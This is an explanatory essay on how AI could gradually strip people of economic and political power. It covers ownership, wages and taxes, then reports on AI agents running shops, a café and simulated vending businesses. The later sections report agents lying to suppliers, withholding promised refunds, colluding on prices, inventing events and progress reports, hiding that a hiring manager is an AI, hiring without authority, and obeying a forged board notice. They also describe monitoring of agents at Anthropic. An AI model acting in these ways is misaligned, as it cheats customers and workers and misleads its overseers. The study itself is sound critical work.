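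Governments could prevent this with taxes and rules, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments listen to people partly because they depend on people's work and taxes. They argue that culture could also shift once AI produces most of it. Losing influence in one of these areas makes it harder for people to resist losing it in the others. A peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning later in 2025.

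### Who decides what an economy of 100 makes

The argument so far is about wages, but people also earn money from capital, meaning the companies, machines and land they own. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and people own all of its capital.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 5 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 95 |
| Invested in new machines and buildings | 20 | 80 |
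| People's spending on themselves | 80 | 20 |

Human demand directs 80 of the 100 before automation and 20 afterwards. People then still earn the whole 100 on paper, but companies keep 80 to reinvest, so people can spend only their 5 in wages and the 15 that companies pay out.

Much depends on how many people own the capital. Suppose this economy has 100 people earning equal wages, and ten of them own all the capital. Before automation, the other 90 earn 54 and spend all of it. Afterwards they have 4.5 to spend, while the ten owners have 15.5. If these shares stayed the same, output would have to grow twelvefold before the 90 could spend as much as they used to. If all 100 people owned equal amounts of capital, each would spend a quarter of the former average after automation, and fourfold growth would make up the loss.

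How much people can spend also depends on whether the capital ever pays out. If the old economy would have grown by 3% a year and the new one grows by 30%, then within about six years people spend more than they would have in the old one, even though they never get more than a fifth of output. If the new economy grows by 5% a year, this takes about 72 years. If companies reinvest a larger share every year until they pay owners nothing, people have only their wages to spend, however fast the economy grows.

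An owner who wants her money sooner can sell her shares. But if another person buys them, the buyer has less to spend on himself, so human demand hardly changes. For people as a whole to spend more, companies have to make fewer machines and more consumer goods, and somebody has to get the agents to do that.

*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines people's economic power as their share of all income from labour, including the income that AI labour earns. This measure leaves out ownership, so it must fall to zero when AI does all the work, even if every person is a rich shareholder. The "complete collapse" that the paper predicts therefore follows from its definition.

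*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) includes ownership in its model, with households that differ in skill and savings. In a case where automation makes the economy much more productive, total consumption is 18% higher with automation than without it (1.474 against 1.246), and the stock of capital is 63% larger. Yet low-skilled households with little wealth consume less than they would without automation. A tax high enough to stop automation would protect their wages but give up the whole gain. Transfers or wider ownership could protect these households without that loss.

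### Whether wages would really disappear

Some economists doubt the fall from 60 to 5. In June 2026 Patel interviewed two economists who study advanced AI, Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Philip Trammell of the research group Epoch. Imas recalled that in the 1820s David Ricardo predicted machinery would cause mass unemployment. Machines did take over the jobs Ricardo had in mind, but goods became cheaper, people spent the savings on services, and employment among Americans of prime working age is now higher than at any time except around 2000.

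Imas thought that demand for human work might last wherever buyers value the person who does it. In one of his experiments, people bid real money for art prints and offered much more for a unique print by a human artist than for a unique print by AI. When they heard that there would be 500 copies, their offers for the human artist's print fell sharply, but those for the AI print did not change. A patient may also pay extra for a doctor who delivers the diagnosis in person, even if AI does everything else. Imas stressed that nobody has the data to say how many jobs are like this.

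Trammell expected the share of such work to become negligible, though he thought it could go either way. He imagined a Mongolian economist long ago predicting that people would soon have enough horses and yogurt and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of other things to buy. Trammell also pointed out that no product is fully automated yet. If one counts the work in every part and machine along the supply chain, capital earns only about half of what Americans pay for computers and electronics.

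Patel added that money would drain out of the human part of the economy. A barista spends some of her pay on things that machines make, but the machines don't buy her coffee. Even the hope for human work therefore depends partly on ownership, because the drain stops only if the machines' owners are people who spend their profits on human services.

### Can owners insist on being paid?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, the AI researcher Tom Davidson focused on ownership. If AI agents earn no wages and own nothing, he argued, all income goes to the people who own capital, and AI advisers could invest it for them as skilfully as anyone. Because few people might own much, he expected power to concentrate among them, but he saw no reason why all people would lose it unless the AI was misaligned. He guessed that a world where everyone lost control despite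 loyal AI was ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a disaster from disloyal AI. He therefore expected what earlier sections call owner alignment to protect the owners, but doubted that it would protect everyone else.

Millidge had already argued against relying on ownership in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). He compared people who live off an AI economy to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, so they were in an excellent position to own the factories and railways too, but within 100 to 200 years they had lost their dominance, in many countries without violence.

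One cause was that wealth took new forms. New companies in new industries grew fastest, and landowners had to recognise them and buy into them in time. A modern investor can't fully avoid this problem by buying an index fund, because such funds track established companies and miss most start-ups. One commenter on Davidson's post noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Others replied that the same rules would also keep out most AI agents, so the rules explain inequality among people better than they explain people losing wealth to machines.

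Owners also fail to capture gains they cannot foresee. A landowner knew what a field would yield but had little idea what a factory on it might earn. If he rented out the land at the farmland rate of 10 and the factory made 100 before rent, the industrialist kept 90. Millidge expected AI agents to build up capital of their own from gains like these.

Millidge then showed how a small loss compounds. If existing owners keep 99% of the economy in each round of growth and newcomers take 1%, the owners' share falls by half in about 69 rounds. He thought existing owners today keep less than half of the new value. If they keep 50% in each round, their share drops below 1% in seven rounds.

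The comparison is incomplete, however, because the industrialists who displaced the aristocracy were people who owned what they earned, while an AI agent that manages a company for its shareholders doesn't. If the company overtakes older ones, its shareholders gain and other shareholders lose, but people still own everything. For capital to pass to AI, the law would have to let agents own property, or someone would have to set up a company that no person owned. Davidson saw no competitive reason for either, since a person can compete just as well by letting AI earn money for her unsupervised. Millidge himself thought there was little economic incentive to build fully independent agents, and expected them to arise through mistakes, malice or a gradual extension of their freedom.

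*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal to let AI agents act through corporations, discusses the objection that such corporations would accumulate resources and speed up people's loss of power. It replies that the returns from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that protection against this kind of loss has to be political.

Davidson expected competition to keep AI agents poor even if the law let them earn and save. If an agent earns 10 an hour and costs 2 an hour to run, someone will run more copies until the wage is close to 2. The agents then spend everything they earn on computing power, and the money goes to the owners of the computers. A commenter objected that by the same reasoning companies could never grow, because competition would push their revenue down to their costs, yet some companies earn more than they spend and use the surplus to build a lasting lead. Davidson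 agreed that wages would probably not fall all the way to the cost of running an agent, but thought they would come close.

Millidge's last reason does not require AI to own anything. Shareholders already have little control over managers, who know the business far better and can give it all their attention. They would have even less control over AI managers in industries that no person understands. This affects the 80 that companies reinvest in the example. Agents might buy more computers to earn more for the owners later, or because the agents are inclined to run more copies of themselves. The accounts would show investment in both cases. Davidson found this possibility interesting when a commenter raised it, and noted that it is a problem even if AI agents earn no wages. It is also Ely and Szentes's problem of the hidden type, applied to whole companies rather than single machines.

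Davidson then wrote the best case he could against his own view. In it, about 20 leading AI developers compete, along with hundreds of companies that adapt their models. To keep up, people have to use AI agents that put more than 99% of what they produce towards the agents' own aims and give their users the rest. Few people object, because nobody is going hungry and AI that tells uncomfortable truths sells badly. Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, because the leaders of a few countries and companies could ask truthful advisers what was coming and agree to stop it.

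Millidge thought people would probably live much better during the decades or centuries of transition, even as their share of the economy shrank towards zero. On the other side of the debate, David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people would not keep receiving some small rent forever.

### Investment that nobody spends

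Economists answer worries about reinvestment by saying that people invest in order to consume later. An economy that puts 80 out of every 100 units of output into machines now can make far more for people later. This answer works if the owners eventually want to consume, but wealth grows fastest for the owners who want to consume least.

Suppose two owners start with equal wealth and both earn 10% a year on it. One spends half of her income, so her wealth grows by 5% a year. The other spends a tenth of his, so his wealth grows by 9%. At first they spend 30% of their joint income. After 100 years he is about 42 times as rich as she is, and together they spend about 11%. Human demand has fallen to about a third of its former share of income, even though both owners are human and their agents are perfectly loyal. Their joint spending has also grown about a thousandfold, so neither has much reason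 to complain. People who own nothing may suffer, because they have to bid against these owners for land.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel expected this kind of divergence. The economist Thomas Piketty had argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel thought he was probably wrong about the past, when extra machines were worth little without extra workers to use them. As the rich accumulated capital, its value fell and wages rose. Full automation would remove this limit on inequality. In their view, nearly everything would end up with the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated investors in AI, unless governments taxed capital worldwide. Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), disputed both that labour's share of income would fall to zero and that such a tax would be essentially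 the only remedy.

The blog No Set Gauge had argued instead that if everyone has equally good AI advisers, everyone earns the same return, and each person's share of all wealth stays where it was when AI took over the work. Scott Alexander discussed this argument in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*. In the example of the two owners, equal returns keep their shares fixed only if they also save at the same rate, and in either case a person who starts with no wealth still has none.

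In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that Trammell and Patel's conclusion followed from their assumptions, including the unstated ones. But he saw no reason to assume that people would keep owning the capital, or keep control at all, if AI systems and robots multiply without limit and can replace every worker.

Companies may also need people as savers, which the argument about workers and customers leaves out. Pension contributions and bank deposits pay for some of the machines that companies buy. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) defines "automation breakaway" as the point where automation can finance its own expansion without workers' savings. Whether automation stays past that point depends on how much the economy produces and how income is divided between labour and capital. The model treats this question separately from whether people still have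 jobs. Companies could therefore stop needing people's savings while still employing many people, who would then lose one means of influence without seeing a rise in unemployment as a warning.

### Votes and taxes

A citizen without wages or shares can still vote. Davidson argued that if AI agents did earn large incomes, governments could easily tax away more than half of that income and give it to people. Even a modest tax changes the result of Millidge's calculation. If people lose 1% of their share of the economy to AI owners in each round, their share shrinks towards zero without a tax. If taxes return 2% of the AI owners' share to people in each round, people's share settles at two thirds, where their gains equal their losses.

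*Gradual Disempowerment* replied, in the comments on Davidson's post, that property rights and taxes depend on the state to enforce them. The more people rely on dividends and transfers, the more they need the state to stay on their side. Officials can also keep collecting money in someone's name after he has lost any say over it. British customs officers once raised money that the king could spend. Their successors still work for "His Majesty", who has almost no influence over the rates or the revenue. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly: Charles I was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. In the commenter's view, this history looks more like a violent takeover by AI than a gradual loss of control.

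*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a state funded by AI taxes to one funded by oil. Such a state does not need its citizens' work, so it has less reason to look after them. The paper proposes that governments pass a tax on AI use before they lose the incentive to do so. It also claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for the two Gulf states, which spend oil money on public jobs, health care and subsidies for their citizens but give them little say in government. This makes them closer to an example of relative disempowerment. Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, has kept both its welfare state and its voters' power. The comparison supports acting early, but it does not show that states stop serving people whenever they stop needing their labour.

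Voters would also have time to react while most of them still had jobs. Imas cited Andy Hall's argument that a two-percentage-point rise in unemployment is enough to change politics completely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario, notes that such accounts assume technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. A political revolt could interrupt that progress. But Imas thought slow, steady job losses might be among the worst cases, because they never look like an emergency. American telephone companies took about 20 years, from 1920 to 1940, to automate their switchboards, and the operators mostly found other work at lower pay.

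To make people less dependent on later governments, Davidson suggested that the state tax AI once and give everyone some capital. People would have to invest it and could spend only the returns. In the economy of 100 people, suppose output has grown to 1,000 and is divided in the same proportions, so that wages come to 50 and payouts to 150. The 90 people without shares together earn 45, less than the 54 they had before automation. If they received a third of all the shares, they would get another 50 a year, for a total of 95.

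They would still rely on the agents to keep paying dividends and on the courts to recognise their shares. A commenter who answered on Kulveit's behalf said this is riskier than relying on wages, because a worker who loses her savings can go back to work, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

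## What happened when AI agents were given businesses to run

The arguments of 2025 were mostly about companies that did not exist yet, but a few researchers and journalists had begun letting AI agents run small businesses, some real and some simulated, and recording what went wrong. Some agents sold goods below cost by mistake. Some were too helpful to customers and gave away the owner's money. Others made money wrongfully, such as by lying to suppliers. Mistakes and excessive generosity lose money, so an owner has good reason to correct them, and her rivals will take her customers if she doesn't. But lying can make money, so competition may reward it.

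### How much of a company AI runs in 2026

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which in September 2026 published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models carry out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human help. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its research work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5.

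Anthropic rated its own work, using Slack messages and other internal records, and it calls the index a prototype. The index covers only research and development, so it leaves out much of what managers do, such as setting prices and signing contracts.

AI can also do a large share of the work while making few of the important decisions. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. The essay distinguishes between carrying out a task someone else has specified, working out how to reach a goal, and choosing which problems are worth solving. In an AI-run company, the agents would have to do all three.

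About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. According to Mint, they made more than a billion decisions that month. Software checks every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month. A second program looks for suspicious patterns afterwards. It flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. Anthropic's staff still supervise the agents, but software selects most of the problems they see.

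The agents also depend heavily on the staff. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that agents at Anthropic now work six hours for every hour an employee works. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, which covers the same study, adds that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer a question or approve a step. If the six hours include the waiting, the agents do about 1.2 hours of work for each human hour. Anthropic tripled in size within a year, although juniors' share of its technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025.

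METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It found that Anthropic's researchers use Claude mainly as an assistant, and that the company's progress doesn't yet depend on fully autonomous work, though this might change soon. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* points out that readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the published report.

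Anthropic also interviewed 58 of its business customers, from dentists' offices to hedge funds. According to a summary by Head Topics, employees had lost their jobs to automation at only two of the businesses, but about two thirds had hired fewer people because of AI. The sample was not random, since it included only customers who agreed to talk to their supplier. Nobody has documented a sizeable company that runs without people, so the evidence on how AI-run companies behave comes from very small businesses and simulations.

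### Project Vend: a shop in an office

The best-known of these businesses is a shop that Anthropic set up in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money at first but later had few loss-making weeks.

The first version was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and write to its customers on Slack. Through what looked like an email system, it could also ask Andon's staff to restock the fridge and order from wholesalers, though Andon was secretly the wholesaler too. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes part of the instructions, which made Claudius the owner of the business, tasked it with generating profits and warned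 that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

The customers were Anthropic employees, who could talk to Claudius as much as they liked and immediately tried to make it misbehave. The experiment was therefore a harsh test of how easily Claudius could be fooled, but it is a poor guide to how ordinary shoppers would treat such a shop.

Many of the losses came from incompetence. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge that had it for free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. After an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes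 cost. Anthropic attributes the shop's steepest loss to these cubes.

Claudius also lost money by being too accommodating. Employees persuaded it to issue discount codes and then to lower earlier quotes to match, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. With that discount, a product that costs $10 and is priced at $13, a 30% markup, sells at a loss for $9.75. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

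Claudius also told customers false things. For a while it asked them to send payments to an account it had made up. On 31 March 2025 it described a conversation with an Andon employee who did not exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then invented a meeting at which security had explained its behavior as an April Fool's joke, and went back to normal. Anthropic does not know what caused this.

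Unlike a lie told to a supplier to get a lower price, these falsehoods earned the shop nothing, and the false payment account could only lose it money. But a customer who pays into the wrong account is harmed whether or not the shop gains. Claudius did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

Andon had similar results elsewhere. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines with sales of more than $14,000. None made a meaningful profit, even though Andon's staff regularly stepped in. The agents often put pleasing customers before making money. One agent sold store credit at its happy-hour discount. If a customer pays 80 for credit worth 100 and spends it a week later, the shop has in effect borrowed 80 for a week at 25% interest.

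### A manager for the shopkeeper

For the second phase, Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It still had to check with a person before every purchase, so AI still did not run the shop entirely. The shop added machines, in New York and London as well as San Francisco, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

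Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval Claudius needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away fell by half. Seymour rejected over a hundred of Claudius's requests to go easy on customers but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, partly replacing discounts with concessions that can cost the shop more. If an item costs the shop 2 and sells for 3, a 20% discount still leaves a profit of 0.40, while a full refund for a customer who keeps the item leaves a loss of 2.

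The two agents sometimes had long exchanges at night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concluded that the shop might have begun to make money in spite of its chief executive, Seymour. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. In Patel's company of copies, agents in every department would share blind spots in the same way.

A third agent, Clothius, designed and sold custom T-shirts, hats and stress balls, and did better. Anthropic thinks this was partly because it had a separate job, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink. One of the most useful changes was a simple checklist that required Claudius to research a product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. This made prices higher and waits longer, but also more realistic.

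The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because Anthropic introduced newer models, better tools and more agents over the same months and kept revising the instructions. Its employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts.

As another trick, an engineer proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a fixed price. Seymour was enthusiastic and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the price had risen to $0.80, the shop would have owed the engineer $60. Another employee then told the agents that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures, and Seymour cancelled the plan. Seymour had failed to check whether the deal was legal, but it hadn't set out to break the law for profit.

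When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius offered that employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone. In a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee claimed, without evidence, to speak for a whole department. Claudius accepted the claim and ended up announcing that an employee named Mihir had become the actual chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to take back control.

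Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try the system in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money. The reporters also showed the agents a forged document in which the board suspended Seymour's authority and all sales for profit. Seymour accepted it after some discussion with Claudius, and everything in the machine became free.

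These failures helped the customers at the owner's expense. Giving away a games console is a failure of owner alignment, even if it delights the recipient. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to run the business like a friend who wants to be nice. Anthropic's newsroom shop went broke even though it had no rivals, and a company with rivals couldn't keep this up for long.

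### A shop and a café with human staff

In 2026 Andon moved on to businesses with rent to pay and human employees. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card and instructions to make a profit. The budget would cover about 13 months of rent if Luna spent it on nothing else. Luna chose the products for the shop, Andon Market, designed its branding, commissioned a mural, advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two people. AllMind AI's *An AI started and employed an entire store with $100,000* mentions staffing mistakes on the opening weekend.

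According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna did not tell some applicants that it was an AI, because it judged that knowing would make them less likely to take the job. Unlike the lies in simulations, this involved real people. It is a mild case of seeking a business advantage by wrongful means, since an applicant might reasonably want to know that her boss would be an AI.

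Andon limited the harm Luna could do to its two workers. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon itself employs them, guarantees their pay and gives them full legal protection. Lukas Petersson, one of Andon's founders, describes the aim as zero human "decision-makers", which still allows people to do the physical work.

In the blog post *On Running a Real Business*, Andon Market's AI agent, Luna, claims to make dozens of decisions a day about orders, prices, staff schedules and publicity, most of them without human input. When a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy, it asks "the Board". The Board therefore does some of the managing, so Andon Market is only partly run by AI. Luna's account is also weak evidence of its independence, because such agents have often described things that did not happen.

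In mid-April 2026 Andon opened a café in Stockholm. An agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, manages it, and human baristas make the coffee. In its first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs, though the café had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes these details from Andon's account.

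The barista Kajetan Grzelczak, whom Mona hired, told the news agency AFP that "ordering isn't really her strong suit". In Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, he describes the "wall of shame" he built to display Mona's unnecessary purchases. Staff also complained that Mona messaged them at all hours, despite their right to disconnect after work, according to Pulse's *Inside the Stockholm Cafe Managed Entirely by Gemini*. Mona doesn't sleep, so it has little reason to wait until morning unless someone tells it to. The free time the baristas lost doesn't appear in the café's accounts, unlike the money Andon spent on the eggs.

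In May, Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since opening and had less than $5,000 left of its original budget. New cafés often lose money in their first weeks because they have to buy equipment and supplies before they have regular customers, so these figures are a poor guide to how well the café will do later. But they show that Andon was paying for Mona's mistakes. A company without such a backer would have to improve its ordering, raise prices, cut its staff's hours or close, and nobody has yet seen which Mona would choose.

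### Agents as founders

The journalist Evan Ratliff started a company, HurumoAI, in which AI agents filled every post but his. People could at least see the goods in the real shops and the café, but Ratliff's agents misled him with progress reports on work that nobody had done. By May 2026 the company had no revenue. It had hardly any customers, and they lost nothing.

In Christiano's 2021 story, machines falsify results because they have learned that good news wins approval. Ratliff's agents may have made up results without any such aim, because a language model asked to describe a week's work tends to produce a plausible description whether or not the work was done. The effect on the founder is similar, since he cannot use the reports to run the company.

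The Listen trial of July 2026 got further, with paying users but no profit after about 2,000 interviews and 100 concepts. The agents could do much of the work of finding out what customers wanted. People still had to open the accounts and approve the spending, and that approval was also the owners' best chance to stop a bad decision.

Adding agents does not seem to make a company stricter in its decisions. Andon's founders, in Latent Space's *Reality*, say that groups of agents drift back into behaving like helpful assistants. Similarly, in Project Vend, an AI chief executive whose job was to refuse requests approved most of them. In that shop, dividing the work helped more than adding a boss. A merchandise agent and a food agent have different tasks, but a boss built on the same model as its employee is useful only if the two disagree.

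### A simulated year of selling

Trials with real shops are slow and expensive, and each can be run only once, so Andon also built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business. The second version lasts a simulated year. Each agent starts with $500, pays daily fees, finds suppliers (some of whom try to cheat it), haggles over prices, and deals with late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that Andon averages the final bank balance over five runs. Andon estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

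The agents had instructions to do whatever it took to maximise the balance, and the score counts only money. If an agent promises a customer a $3 refund and doesn't pay it, it ends the year $3 richer than if it had paid, unless the customer's complaint costs it money later.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the record with $5,478 until February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018, about 46% more. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that in doing so the model told a customer it had processed a refund when it hadn't, deceived suppliers about its purchase history and tried to coordinate prices with competitors. It still earned only about an eighth of Andon's estimate for a strong human strategy, so an agent can begin to cheat before it becomes an excellent manager.

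Claudius had given refunds and discounts to almost anyone who asked. About a year later, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the same developer, kept money it had promised to return. Better models may explain some of the change, but the two agents also had different instructions. Claudius was told to generate profits, while Opus 4.6 was told to do "whatever it takes". Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, also reports that the model worked out it was in a simulation. Its behavior there may not show how it would act in a real business.

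The opposing view is that the instruction makes the test fairer. Real owners also tell their managers to do whatever it takes, and decent managers understand that this does not include withholding refunds they owe customers. If a model is honest only when told to be, its customers depend on the owner to include that instruction. Running the same models with an instruction to maximise profit honestly would show how much of the misconduct came from the wording. Claude Opus 4.7 behaved much less ethically on Vending-Bench than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which suggests that the wording is not the whole explanation.

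Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview all deceived others and sought power in order to win, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon found no such behaviour in Opus 4.8, released in May, although the model still took part in some price-fixing. It also earned less.

The evidence that honesty costs money is thin. Opus 4.8 also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a spatial reasoning test where lying gives no advantage, so it may just have been weaker at some of these tasks. According to the tracking site Distill Intelligence, the next model, Claude Fable 5, behaved worse than its predecessor and still performed poorly despite cheating.

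In the newest result, from July 2026, Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 in Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several agents sell against each other, as Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports. That figure can't be compared directly with the $8,018 that Opus 4.6 earned alone. Opus 5 also misbehaved in ways that did not depend on having rivals. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it made up offers from other suppliers to get lower prices and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that the model might not behave this way in a live business.

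### What improves as models improve

Better models and tools have reduced incompetence more clearly than the other two failures. Claudius stopped selling most items at a loss once it could see what they had cost. Mona's eggs suggest that progress is slower when an agent needs to know about a place it cannot see. Mona needs somebody to tell it that a kitchen has no stove, which a barista would notice within seconds.

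Excessive helpfulness has also declined, though less reliably. Better instructions stopped many of Claudius's discounts but did not prepare it for people who kept inventing new tricks, and the newsroom's forged document fooled the chief executive as well. In simulations where the agent has strict orders to make money, this generosity largely gives way to the opposite fault, but the simulated customers may be much less persistent than the journalists were.

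Misconduct has not steadily risen or fallen. It was rare in the early shops, common in several models of early 2026, nearly absent in Opus 4.8 and common again in Opus 5. Developers can evidently influence it, since these models came from one company within six months. Weak agents may also lack the skill to cheat well. To invent a rival supplier's offer, an agent has to know roughly what a real one would be and remember what it has already claimed. Better models can do this more easily, so they need stronger reasons not to cheat.

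Owners will probably correct these faults in the order they notice them. A shop that gives away tungsten cubes shows a loss within weeks, while unpaid refunds make the accounts look better. Anthropic suggested training future AI shopkeepers by rewarding sound business decisions, which should stop them from selling cubes at a loss. This training could also teach them to cheat, depending on what counts as a sound decision and how long the trainer waits before judging it.

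Suppose a shop gets 20 justified requests for a $3 refund each month. Ignoring them all saves $60 a month, but each month one of the 20 customers stops buying as a result, which costs the shop $5 of profit in that month and every later one. After a year, the shop has saved $720 and lost $390, so it is $330 ahead. After three years, it has saved $2,160 and lost $3,330, so it is $1,170 behind. An agent trained on one-year results would learn to ignore the requests, even though an owner who planned to keep the shop for three years would be better off paying the refunds.

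## Experiments on competition: what AI sellers do to win

Most of the agents that ran shops and simulated vending machines had no rivals. When sellers compete for customers, a method that wins customers can spread whether or not it is good for those customers. Several groups of researchers have tested how language models behave when they compete as advertisers, contractors and shopkeepers. The sellers generally got better at whatever earned them money, while qualities that buyers didn't check or pay for mostly got worse.

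### Honesty when buyers see only the pitch

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) takes its title from Alexander's essay about destructive competition. In it, El and Zou trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronic goods, speeches for political candidates and social media posts about the news. Each model wrote two versions based on a real product description, biography or article, with instructions to stay faithful to it. Twenty people simulated by another model, GPT-4o mini, then chose the version they preferred. GPT-4o mini played them from short character sketches, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

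El and Zou then trained each model to write more like the winners. One method used only the winning text. The other, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the audience had thought of both versions. The trained models competed against their untrained selves on new products, candidates and articles, so a win rate of 50% would mean training had made no difference. GPT-4o checked the texts for faults.

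The table gives the results for text feedback. In the sales task, a text counts as faulty if it makes a misleading claim; in the other two tasks, it counts as faulty if it contains a figure that is not in the source.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Faulty texts before | Faulty texts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
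| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six cases, the model won more often and also produced more faulty texts. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description named no material. One post reported 80 deaths in a bombing instead of 78. Populist language in the speeches and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts also became more common.

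The paper's summary reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from versions of Llama trained by different methods. The 14% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more per thousand. In the version that gained 6.3% in sales, misleading pitches rose by only 5.7%.

Lying therefore probably did not produce most of the success. With text feedback, Llama won about 59 more sales contests in every thousand but wrote only about three more misleading pitches, unless the checker missed many. Qwen's misleading pitches rose by 40%, but its sales barely changed. The false claims look more like a by-product of a persuasive style than the reason it worked. The style persuaded people, who preferred the trained Llama's product texts in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

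The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the character sketches with demographic profiles, misleading pitches still rose by 18% on average and populist speeches by 19%. Invented figures in speeches did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Developers can refuse some training of this kind. OpenAI's service blocked El and Zou from training GPT-4o mini on the election task but allowed them to train it for sales and social media.

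The simulated shoppers could not catch a lie, because they chose between two pitches without seeing the original description and never received the product. A real customer who ordered a silicone case and got a plastic one could return it or write a bad review. El and Zou suggest that feedback from real users might reduce the problem for this reason.

### Bidders who promise too much

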